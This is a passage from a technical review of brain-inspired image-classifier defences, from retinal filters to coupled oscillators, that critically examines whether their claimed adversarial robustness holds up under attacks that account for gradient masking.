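*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a block in front of the VOneBlock, which one of the three helped design. The new block imitates the retina and the relay station between retina and cortex. It subtracts the local brightness and divides by it, applies filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, and in one pathway also divides by the local contrast. Together, the two blocks improved robustness to common corruptions by about 18% in relative terms. This isn't comparable to the similar headline figure given earlier, because Piper and colleagues report no tests against adversarial attacks.

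An attack would be easy to run, since every operation in the new block has a usable gradient. Dividing by contrast could even help the attacker. In a nearly uniform patch of sky with a contrast of 0.02, it multiplies a small change by 50, compared with 5 in a patch with a contrast of 0.2. Adding a constant to the divisor would limit this amplification, but testing would still be needed to find out whether the block improves or reduces robustness under attack.

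*Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs* (Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) also extends the VOneBlock, by adding the influence of a neuron's surroundings. A V1 neuron responds directly to a small part of the image, but activity in the surrounding area can strengthen or weaken this response. The network applies Gabor filters, adds noise, and then divides each response by a signal from its surroundings. If the divisor were one plus the surrounding activity, a response of 0.6 with a surround of 0.5 would become 0.4. An attacker could lower it to 0.3 by raising the surround to 1, without changing the centre, so a proper attack has to follow the gradient through the divisor as well.

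Mohammed and colleagues report that their network beat AlexNet, ResNet50 and the original VOneNet under PGD on both CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet. Under Carlini–Wagner attacks, they claim a lead only on ImageNet, and only for the stronger variants, and describe the network's performance on CIFAR-10 as relatively strong. An advantage that shrinks from PGD to Carlini–Wagner can be a sign of a flat loss, as it may have been for SOBlock, but the two methods can also limit the perturbation differently, so the difference alone is weak evidence of one. Mohammed and colleagues do not explain whether they averaged gradients over the noise or carried them through the front end, and they give no accuracies or perturbation budgets, so the size of the claimed robustness cannot be measured.

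### The gap-junction filter

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, report much larger gains and also provide the evidence against them. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. In their filter, each pixel drives one model photoreceptor, whose voltage V changes as follows:

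C · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E) + g Σ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ, summed over the neighbours j.

Here C is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right lets the voltage leak back to its resting value E. The second is the current through the gap junctions, which pulls each cell's voltage towards those of its neighbours. Iᵢ is the current produced by light. After simulating 300 milliseconds, the filter takes the largest absolute voltage of each cell, rescales these values to the range of an ordinary image, and passes them to a standard network.

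The experiments used CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale. FGSM used a perturbation budget of 0.015, and PGD used a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) with 30 steps. In the last two columns, the network was also trained on images with random black and white pixels.

| Network behind the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, noise training | PGD, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
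| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

The best of these figures is 11 points above the best result from adversarial training on colour CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With noise training, PGD did less damage than FGSM to two of the three networks despite having twice the budget, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. PGD's steps were also short, at 0.0012 each, so a pixel value reaches the limit of 0.03 only if at least 28 of the 30 steps go in the same direction.

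The larger problem is that neither attack took the filter into account. Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations by feeding unfiltered images to the standard network, and applied the filter only afterwards. BPDA would at least have run the filter in the forward pass. The results amount to a transfer attack from a poor surrogate, because the network used to compute the perturbations had been trained on filtered images but was given unfiltered ones.

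Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network with 600 time steps and backpropagated through it. FGSM and PGD succeeded with these gradients, the perturbations resembled those for an unprotected network, and the improvement in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably masked the true gradient. In the abstract, they still describe the filtered network as more robust than other defences.

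They attribute the masking to nonlinear operations, but the voltage equation is linear, so each voltage at any moment is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, much like the smoothing in KerCNN. Only taking the peak and rescaling are nonlinear. This explains why the gradient was so useful once the attack included it.

The same mistake affects their geometric explanation. They describe the correct category as a deep well that perturbations can hardly escape, partly because the DeepFool attack needed over ten times as many iterations to find an adversarial image. But DeepFool also used gradients that ignored the filter, and the characteristic shape disappeared from their plots of the decision boundary when the gradients passed through the filter.

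Yue and colleagues defend the original test by pointing out that the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker calculates the gradient on a model outside the visual system, so the lack of feedback would protect a retina only from attackers who have no model of it.

### Training a network to match brain recordings

Neural guidance changes how a network is trained but not its structure. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The main experiments used data from one person who had viewed about 10,000 photographs.

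That is too few images to train a classifier, so they first trained a separate network for each of seven visual areas to predict the area's response to any image. They froze these predictors and used them to guide the classifiers, each of which minimised

classification loss + α · ‖n(x) − g(x)‖²

where g(x) is the predicted brain response to image x, n(x) is the classifier's own estimate of it, and α sets the weight of the guidance. The estimate comes from an extra output attached to the classifier's last layer of features. After training, they removed this output, which left an ordinary ResNet-18 with no noise, filter or loop. PGD therefore had exact gradients, and AutoAttack could run as designed.

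On 50 ImageNet categories, all seven guided networks resisted PGD better than the controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least. The benefit grew for later areas and was largest for the temporal-occipital area (TO). The same order appeared under AutoAttack. Controls guided by random signals, or by brain responses to the wrong images, gained nothing, so the benefit depended on the information in the responses. On CIFAR-100, the gains were smaller.

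Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, so the scores are not robust accuracies. A network that falls from 80% to 40% gets the same score as one that falls from 60% to 30%. The ranking of brain areas is uncertain. TO had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues say this could explain its lead.

Older experiments, mostly with recordings from V1, give more reason for caution about what the brain data contribute. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that some of these studies found comparable benefits when they replaced the recordings with noise of similar statistics. In the same APGD tests as the VOneBlock, a network trained to match mouse V1 also fell behind at larger budgets. Jain and colleagues guided a network with recordings from three macaque brain areas at once, but tested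 it only on corrupted images.

### Does guidance just teach a network to ignore fine detail?

The gains may simply arise because guidance makes a network rely less on fine detail, where perturbations are easy to hide. If so, training on blurred images might produce the same gains without brain scans. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea.

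They trained five networks per condition, each from different random starting weights. They then attacked the networks with L-infinity PGD at seven budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255, using 2,500 validation images from the same 50 categories. They summarised robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. This area doesn't show robust accuracy at a standard budget, or whether an advantage comes from 1/255 or 7/255.

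They then examined which spatial frequencies the perturbations used. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine detail. A perturbation concentrates on what the network is most sensitive to, so its frequencies show what the network relies on. The table shows how the use of four frequency bands correlated with the gain in robustness across the guided and control networks.

| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
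|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

People rely most on the band from 28 to 56 to recognise objects, so a correlation of 0.98 seems to strongly support a frequency explanation. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues trained unguided networks to prefer particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the patterns outside the chosen band, which destroys recognisable structure there without changing the strength of any frequency.

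The networks shifted towards the chosen frequency bands, but those biased towards the human band became less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias did more harm. A bias towards low frequencies helped a little at most, although it changed the networks' frequency use much more than guidance did. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. The shift in frequencies therefore seems to be mostly a side effect of guidance. Shao and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from how guided networks arrange images of different categories relative to one another, which these experiments did not manipulate.

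They chose to alter the training images partly because a fixed blurring layer would also alter the gradients available to an attacker. The gap-junction filter shows how misleading such a layer can be. Neural guidance avoids that problem, and its gains under AutoAttack make its robustness claim one of the more credible in this field. A comparison of its gain at 4/255 with that from adversarial training is missing.

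### Attacks on neurons

These designs all assume that the brain's responses are worth copying because they are robust. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by attacking neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream. The recordings came from 21 sites, each picking up one or more neurons.

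Backpropagation through a monkey's brain is impossible, so the researchers fitted an artificial network to the responses at the 21 sites and used it to compute PGD perturbations. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, recorded the responses, and used them to improve the model for the next day. The attacks became steadily more effective over six days. At an L2 budget of 1, the change in response grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

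The measure of sensitivity for one site or network unit was

average over images of (largest change in response within the budget) / σ

where σ is the spread of its responses to different clean images. Dividing by σ makes spikes per second comparable with the activity of an artificial unit. For the networks, Guo and colleagues used white-box PGD with 100 random starts of 250 steps each.

Units in an ordinary ResNet50 changed by more than ten times their normal spread under attack. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in two adversarially trained networks (L2 budget of 3) were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true sensitivity of the IT sites can only be higher than the measured value, because the attacks on them came from an imperfect model.

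The perturbations were small. Changing a single pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73, and people asked to detect perturbations of size 1 were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With perturbations averaging about size 4, an image from a category that a site normally responds to weakly could drive the site as strongly as images from its preferred category. At size 10, such images usually still didn't look like the preferred category, but they produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from that category.

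This undermines the premise that faithfully copying the brain's responses would make a network more robust than existing defences do. If a network's units matched IT neurons perfectly, they would be about as sensitive as those of an adversarially trained network, or more so. Copying could still be worthwhile if it preserved clean accuracy better, but the data give no reason to expect it to increase the maximum achievable robustness.

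These measurements are of single sites, however, and one site's response can change without changing what the monkey recognises. The short exposure may also have left little time for feedback to correct the responses, which Guo and colleagues measured from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. To explain the apparent conflict with robust perception, they suggest that primate vision may be less robust than people think, or that the brain may correct errors across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that reads them out. If the second explanation is right, neural guidance copies the wrong part of the system, because it matches a network's features to brain activity but leaves the decision to an ordinary output layer.

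## Retinal sampling and repeated glances

The front ends discussed so far process every part of an image at the same resolution, whereas people see sharply only around the point they are looking at. This is because photoreceptors are densest in the fovea, the small centre of the retina, and thin out towards the edge. Foveated networks imitate this uneven sampling, and some also take several glances at an image and combine them in a recurrent state. Their designers hope that a perturbation that works for one fixation point (the spot at the centre of a glance) will fail for the next.

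### One glance, step by step

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, built a network with two streams, named after two pathways in the brain. The dorsal stream chooses where to look and the ventral stream recognises the object. Each glance has five steps:

1. The dorsal stream processes the whole image at low resolution and gives every location a saliency score.
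2. It lowers the scores near earlier fixation points, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next fixation point at random from them.
3. The sampler blurs the image, more strongly further from the fixation point, and reads 64 × 64 samples from it.
4. The ventral stream extracts features from these samples and uses them to update a recurrent state, which carries information over from earlier glances.
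5. A classifier computes category scores from the state.

A sample at distance ρ from the centre of the 64 × 64 grid comes from a point at distance e from the fixation point in the image:

e = N · sinh(2bρ/N) / (2 · sinh(bn/N))

Here N is the image width, n is the grid width, and b sets how uneven the sampling is. With N = 224, n = 64 and b = 12, neighbouring samples are 0.8 pixels apart at the fixation point and 12 pixels apart at the edge.

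A random draw has no gradient, so backpropagation cannot train step 2. Choi and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if it led to a good result. Here, it rewards glances that lower the classification loss.

### Why a moving gaze weakens the attack

A perturbation can change the input the network gets from a glance, or it can move the glance to a less useful part of the image. Ordinary gradients capture the first effect because blurring and interpolation respond smoothly to pixel values. They miss the second if the network draws its fixation points at random or picks the highest-scoring location, since a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the choice.

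Let l be a sequence of fixation points and p(l | x) its probability for the image x. To raise the average loss, an attacker needs the gradient

E[∇ℓ(x, l)] + E[ℓ(x, l) · ∇ log p(l | x)]

where E is an average over many runs of the network. The first term holds the fixation points still and measures how the perturbation changes what the glances read. EoT normally estimates only this term. The second measures how the perturbation changes where the network looks. REINFORCE estimates the same kind of term during training, but for the weights instead of the pixels.

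Suppose a glance at the object gives a loss of 0.2 and a glance at the background gives a loss of 2. If the network looks at the background 10% of the time, its average loss is 0.38. A perturbation that makes the background more salient and raises this share to 60% increases the average loss to 1.28, even if neither glance becomes harder to classify. In that case the first term of the gradient is zero, and an attack that uses only that term would never find this perturbation.

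Random fixation points also make the gradient of a single run patchy. In the network of Choi and colleagues, the blur spreads each sample over a patch at most seven pixels wide. Near the edge, where samples are 12 pixels apart, a glance leaves gaps between these patches. The ventral stream's gradient is zero in the gaps, but a glance from another fixation point may sample those pixels. An attack therefore has to average the gradient over many sequences of glances, and the evaluator has to test the finished perturbation on new sequences.

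If the network always picks the highest-scoring location, averaging does not help the attacker. The attacker can instead use BPDA, which replaces the choice with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or use a search method that doesn't need gradients.

### Five fixed fixation points

Vuyyuru and colleagues avoided these problems by setting the fixation points in advance. Their networks sample the image from its centre and from four points towards its corners, then average the category scores from the five glances. The networks carry no recurrent state from one glance to the next, and the attack could differentiate through all the sampling.

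The first design tested, the retinal network, resamples the image densely around the fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. The second, the cortical network, imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in the visual cortex. It cuts out four squares around the fixation point, 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 × 40, and processes each in its own branch. The main baseline applies an ordinary residual network to five plain crops.

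The experiments used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 categories. On full ImageNet, the retinal network had 62.90% clean accuracy, compared with 61.28% for the baseline and 56.32% for the cortical network. Most attacks were PGD with only five steps. With perturbations of up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the retinal and cortical networks were 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, depending on the attack and dataset.

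The retinal network's accuracy on the ten-category set fell quickly as the budget grew:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (1.3/255) | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.01 (2.6/255) | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.02 (5.1/255) | 54.0% | 23.6% |
| 0.05 (12.8/255) | 37.8% | 1.4% |

Even these figures rely on a lenient criterion, which counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the correct category out of the network's top three. The cortical network did somewhat better at the larger budgets, with 34.4% at 0.02 and 9.8% at 0.05. On CIFAR-10, both designs were less robust than an adversarially trained network.

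Vuyyuru and colleagues then removed parts of each design. Shrinking and enlarging the image uniformly made the network less robust than the baseline, so the retinal network's gain came from the uneven sampling. In the cortical network, splitting the computation into branches did not help alone. Blurring helped a little and shrinking the widest crop helped more, but the full set of scales worked best. Combining retinal and cortical sampling was no better than using just one.

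They also tested for gradient masking in several ways:

- PGD was at least as strong as single-step FGSM at every budget.
- In a targeted test at 0.005, perturbations transferred from an ordinary residual network left the retinal network with 93.3% accuracy, while PGD on the network itself left 56.1%.
- PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.5 on the 100-category set.
- PGD found smaller perturbations than a boundary attack, which uses only the network's answers, and it succeeded on images where BPDA failed.

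The first two results are good evidence that the gradients were useful. The last is much weaker evidence, since the boundary attack ran on one photograph and BPDA on two images. For the retinal network, BPDA also replaced the resampling with the identity function in the backward pass. Because resampling moves pixels, this assigns much of the gradient to the wrong ones, and the attack would fail even if the network's gradients were useful.

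*Foveation* counts this work among its evidence for foveation as a defence. The results do support a real gain, but only at small budgets.

### Blur, noise and a frozen gaze

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) describes R-Blur, which keeps the pixels in place but lowers the quality of the image away from the fixation point. R-Blur adds random noise to the image, makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs both more strongly with distance from the fixation point, and mixes them so that colour fades towards the edge. A separate network, trained to predict where people look, chooses five fixation points, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

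The table compares R-Blur with the retinal network and the VOneBlock (the noisy V1 front end) on ImageNet under 25-step APGD. The attack column averages results over several small budgets, and the L-infinity budgets are no larger than about 2/255.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal resampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
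| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur is the most robust of the three biological designs, but adversarial training beats it by 26 points under attack and is slightly more accurate on clean images. R-Blur does better only on corrupted images. The retinal resampling loses almost all of its advantage in this test.

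As with the VOneBlock, noise during training contributed most to R-Blur's robustness, followed by uneven blurring and then the use of several fixation points. Uniform blurring helped only slightly, so foveation accounts for some of the robustness.

For the attacks, Shah and Raj computed the fixation points on the clean image and reused them to classify the perturbed one. They also used the same noise for every image. This gave APGD a deterministic network with usable gradients, but it prevented the attack from moving the fixation points. Choosing the best of 49 fixation points for each image raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by ten percentage points, so an attacker who could steer the network towards bad ones might lower the 17.2% further. Averaging ten gradients per step did not strengthen the attack, which is unsurprising if the noise and fixation points stayed fixed.

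Shah and Raj also tested R-Blur with randomised smoothing, which does not depend on any attack. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the share of votes to certify, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the majority answer. With 100,000 noisy copies for each of 200 images per dataset, R-Blur's certified accuracy at L2 sizes of about 0.5 and 1 was close to its accuracy under APGD. Hidden gradients cannot explain a certificate, so the robustness at these sizes is real for the version that votes over noisy copies with fixed fixation points. However, these sizes are small, since changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by just 1/255 gives an L2 size of 1.52.

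### Random glances, with and without averaging

The model in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kiritani and Ono, 2020) samples the image on rings around the fixation point, evenly spaced in the logarithm of distance. With rings at 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, for example, doubling the size of an object only shifts its pattern outwards by one ring. One recurrent pathway classifies the samples, and another outputs the average position of the next fixation point, to which the network adds Gaussian noise. The first fixation point is also random.

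The PGD attack used 300 steps with a budget of 2/255, but took its gradient only from the classifying pathway. It could differentiate through the sampled pixel values but not through the choice of fixation points, and Kiritani and Ono do not describe averaging over random glances. Their counts of successful and failed attacks with PGD and the score-based SPSA give the following accuracies.

| Attack | Image size | Clean | Under attack |
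|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 224 × 224 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | Original | 55.9% | 29.0% |
| SPSA | 224 × 224 | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| SPSA | Original | 58.7% | 53.0% |

Even this incomplete attack succeeded on 88% of the correctly classified small images, although the paper's title describes the model as robust. The higher accuracy on original-sized images may be an artefact of the random glances. The number of samples doesn't change with image size, so each run reads a smaller share of a large image's pixels, and a gradient from one run is less informative about the next. In this model, the missing gradient path through the fixation points would be easy to add. If each fixation point is written as its average position plus fixed noise, the gradient can pass through the position, and the attacker does not need the REINFORCE term.

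Choi and colleagues ran a more careful attack on their two-stream network. It used 100 PGD steps, backpropagated through the sampling, and averaged the gradient over 40 runs with slightly shifted fixation points. It still had no gradient through the draw itself, so it covered only the first of the two terms. The next table gives its success rates on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories. None of these networks had adversarial training.

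| Network | Clean accuracy | Success at 0.002 | Success at 0.005 | Success at 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 81.75% | 90.1% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Glances with one crop | 75.14% | 64.4% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Glances with two crops | 81.21% | 51.0% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| Glances with retinal sampling | 75.56% | 28.7% | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Retinal sampling made the attack harder. At a perturbation size of 0.007, just under 2/255, the retinal network would have about 16% accuracy if the attack's success rate counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack. In a separate targeted test, an adversarially trained feedforward network was more robust than all the others.

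To explain the difference, Choi and colleagues perturbed an image for one fixation point and then moved the gaze across the image. With plain crops, moving the gaze only shifts the perturbation within the input, and a convolutional network responds similarly to a shifted pattern. Retinal sampling also stretches the pattern as the gaze moves, and the perturbation worked for fixation points within a smaller area.

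They also report that the retinal network corrects itself when it takes more glances. The success rate of a targeted attack on the first 12 glances fell with each glance and kept falling up to glance 24. The decline after glance 12 is not a white-box result, because the attack did not include those later glances. The decline over the first 12 is better evidence, although the attack targeted all 12 at once instead of concentrating on the twelfth, which determined the reported result.

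### More steps or adversarial training?

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) describes S3TA, a network that an attacker can differentiate from end to end because nothing in it is random and no choice is all-or-nothing. A residual network processes the whole image once and produces a 28 × 28 grid of features. At each step, a recurrent controller compares a query with every position in the grid and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The weighted sum of the features updates the controller's state, which determines the next query. The network predicts the category from the controller's state after the last step.

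Every network was trained adversarially on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255, using 10 or 30 PGD steps per training image. The attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong category, using gradients computed through all of the network's unrolled steps.

| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean | Attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 29.5% |
| S3TA, 2 steps | 10 | 72.30% | 33.97% |
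| S3TA, 4 steps | 10 | 72.48% | 37.99% |
| S3TA, 8 steps | 10 | 72.14% | 38.48% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 10 | 72.54% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 36.18% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 30 | 64.55% | 46.11% |

Adding attention with two steps gained 4.5 points, and going from two steps to four gained another 4. The next 12 steps added only 0.7. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a defender can answer a stronger attack with more steps, but most of the benefit comes from the first four. Some of the initial gain may also come from using a finer grid than the 7 × 7 positions at the end of an ordinary residual network. Stronger adversarial training added about 7 points to both architectures but lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 8 points.

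Choi and colleagues tested S3TA without adversarial training. Untargeted PGD succeeded on 94.4% of images at a budget of only 0.002, slightly more often than against the feedforward network. The attention steps therefore improved the robustness from adversarial training but provided none on their own.

The 46.11% also comes from an easier test than usual, because the attack had to reach one particular wrong category. When any wrong category counted as a success, accuracy at 16/255 was 9.8% for S3TA and 6.3% for ResNet-152. Replacing PGD's fixed steps with the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step sizes, lowered accuracy under the targeted attack to 36.83% for S3TA and 26.38% for ResNet-152. S3TA kept its lead, so the advantage of attention seems real.

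Some attacks on S3TA succeeded by drawing attention away from the object. In one example, the perturbation made a group of branches look slightly like a bloodhound, and part of the network's attention moved there. A gradient attack can miss this strategy if the network's fixations are random or all-or-nothing.

### Recent models without an attack on the gaze

Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, tested two existing networks that examine an image through a series of crops, but used only transfer attacks. One of them, GFNet, had 57.82% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD perturbations of 8/255 computed on a smaller residual network, compared with 31.46% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained network scored 47.63%, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 47.91%, so these perturbations hardly tested it. GFNet's higher score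 does not show that it is more robust, because the study did not use attacks computed from GFNet's own gradients.

In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) combine features at several scales and let each layer select which image patches to process, in a single pass. They report an average robustness gain of 27% over DeiT, an ordinary transformer, across 12 attacks. These include both of AutoAttack's APGD attacks, run for 10 steps instead of 100, but not its FAB or Square attacks.

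The following results are for 100 ImageNet categories at 8/255. The percentages in the first column give the target share of patches that each layer processes. FFGSM takes a single step from a random start, and MIFGSM takes ten steps with momentum.

| Network | Clean | APGD | FFGSM | MIFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 8.9% | 21.9% | 0.9% |
| Foveated, 100% | 84.5% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 2.5% |
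| Foveated, 50% | 81.9% | 15.2% | 24.9% | 3.1% |
| Foveated, 20% | 75.4% | 46.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% |

The main version, which processes 50% of the patches, has 3.1% accuracy under MIFGSM, so its average over 12 attacks greatly overstates its robustness. The 20% version looks much better, but single-step FFGSM lowers its accuracy more than APGD does, which can be a sign of gradient masking. This is not conclusive, because FFGSM also lowers accuracy more than APGD on the smallest ordinary DeiT, where ten steps of APGD were evidently too few.

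Patch selection is a stronger reason for doubt. When it uses all patches, the foveated network does slightly worse than DeiT-S under APGD, and its accuracy under that attack rises as the selection becomes stricter. Each selection is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, so Akkaya and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during training, but they did not use this approximation in the attacks. Using it for BPDA would show how much of the 16.6% comes from decisions that the attack could not influence.

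## Coupled oscillators

Two networks of coupled oscillators have some of the highest reported robust accuracies of any brain-inspired design. Miyato and colleagues introduced the first, artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons (AKOrN), which kept 58.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training. The second, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), appeared in September 2026 and adds a form of pretraining to AKOrN. Its reported accuracy is 76.63%, above the 73.71% of the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarially. Both oscillator results come from AutoAttack with gradients averaged over random runs (EoT), a much stronger test than most designs in this field have faced. However, perturbations computed on an ordinary, unrelated network reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, so the 76.63% is too high.

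### From phases to unit vectors

The Kuramoto model describes how oscillators, such as fireflies that flash in rhythm, fall into step. Each oscillator has a phase θ, its position in the cycle, which changes as follows:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's own speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls the two phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

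AKOrN replaces each phase with a vector xᵢ of N numbers whose length is always 1. With N = 2, the vector is an arrow on a circle with one free angle, as in the original model. With N = 4, the vector has three free angles. Only the vector's direction can vary, so an oscillator's state can never be zero, whereas an ordinary unit's output can.

A layer updates its oscillators in four operations:

1. Add up everything that pulls on the oscillator: yᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ. The input cᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer and stays fixed. The lateral weights Jᵢⱼ are learned, and in the convolutional version they form a filter.
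2. Keep only the part of the pull at right angles to the oscillator: Proj(yᵢ) = yᵢ − ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩xᵢ, where ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩ is the dot product. This is the projection.
3. Add the oscillator's own rotation: Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(yᵢ), where Ωᵢ is a learned matrix.
4. Take a step of learned size γ and restore the length to 1: xᵢ ← (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / ‖xᵢ + γΔxᵢ‖. This is the normalisation.

After T such steps, the layer reads out the lengths of weighted sums of oscillators:

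mₖ = ‖Σᵢ Uₖᵢxᵢ‖

The matrices Uₖᵢ are also learned. If they leave the oscillators' vectors unchanged, the sum of two vectors has length 2 when they point the same way, about 1.41 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposite. Rotating both by the same angle doesn't change this length, so the readout measures how closely the oscillators' directions match. A learned function turns these lengths into the next layer's input c, and the oscillators continue from their final directions.

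The convolutional network for CIFAR-10 has three such layers, with filters 9, 7 and 5 positions wide, and each runs for three steps. The mixed network runs its layers for six, four and two steps. Its last layer uses attention, so the connections there depend on the oscillators' current directions. An attacker has to unroll only nine updates for the convolutional network and twelve for the mixed one. Projection, normalisation and vector lengths all have usable gradients unless a vector is exactly zero, so the design doesn't require an attacker to approximate gradients.

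### Does the network settle?

Miyato and colleagues define an energy for the oscillators:

E = −½ Σ xᵢ · Jᵢⱼxⱼ − Σ cᵢ · xᵢ

The network's energy is low when connected oscillators agree with each other and with their inputs. This energy provably never rises if the connections are symmetric, all oscillators rotate in the same way, and this rotation leaves the inputs unchanged. However, the proof covers continuous time, whereas the network takes large steps. The trained networks also have no symmetry constraint, because they performed better without one. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the trained networks absorb a perturbation as they settle.

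Even with a single oscillator, a large step can overshoot and raise the energy. Let x = (1, 0), with a fixed pull y = (3, 1), no rotation and γ = 1. The pull points 18.4° away from the oscillator. The projection reduces the pull to (0, 1), so the step leads to (1, 1) and turns the oscillator by 45°, well past the direction of the pull. The energy rises from −3 to −2.83. Without the projection, the step leads to (4, 1), a turn of only 14°. The table tracks the angle between the oscillator and the pull, with a minus sign when the oscillator has gone past.

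| Step | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4° | 18.4° |
| 1 | −26.6° | 4.4° |
| 2 | 28.2° | 1.1° |
| 3 | −28.0° | 0.3° |

Without the projection, each step multiplies a small angle by about 1/(1 + γ‖y‖), which is always below 1, so the oscillator settles. With the projection, the factor is about 1 − γ‖y‖, and its absolute value exceeds 1 when γ‖y‖ > 2. In the example this factor is −2.16, so three steps can enlarge a tiny deviation about tenfold, flipping its sign each time.

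A lone oscillator eventually swings regularly between two directions. In a layer of coupled oscillators, each one's target also moves, so the motion could be irregular. The loss might then have fine ripples, and a gradient that follows a ripple would poorly predict the effect of an input change of 8/255. Whether the trained networks overshoot like this depends on their learned step sizes and pulls.

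### Robust at N = 2, broken at N = 4

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Miyato and colleagues. None of these networks was trained adversarially. AutoAttack used EoT for the oscillator networks. The last column gives accuracy on images with severe noise, blur and similar damage.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0.00% | 81.5% |
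| AKOrN, convolutional, N = 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% | 83.0% |
| AKOrN, mixed, N = 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% | 86.4% |
| AKOrN, mixed, N = 4 | 93.51% | 0.00% | 84.0% |

The convolutional network scored 58.91%, slightly above the 57.14% of an adversarially trained network from 2020 in the same comparison and about 15 points below the current best. At N = 4 the network loses all its robustness, although it still handles corrupted images better than ResNet-18. Coupled oscillators are therefore not robust in general. Repetition doesn't explain the robustness either, since the control that repeats an ordinary convolution also scored zero.

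The projection matters just as much. In a separate experiment with N = 2, a network with the projection had 84.6% accuracy on clean images and 64.9% under attack. Removing the projection raised clean accuracy to 89.9% and accuracy on corrupted images from 78.3% to 82.4%, but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.1%. The projection made much less difference in the other tasks. Without it, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 51.7% to 45.0%, and the main score for finding objects in images fell from 80.5 to 79.0.

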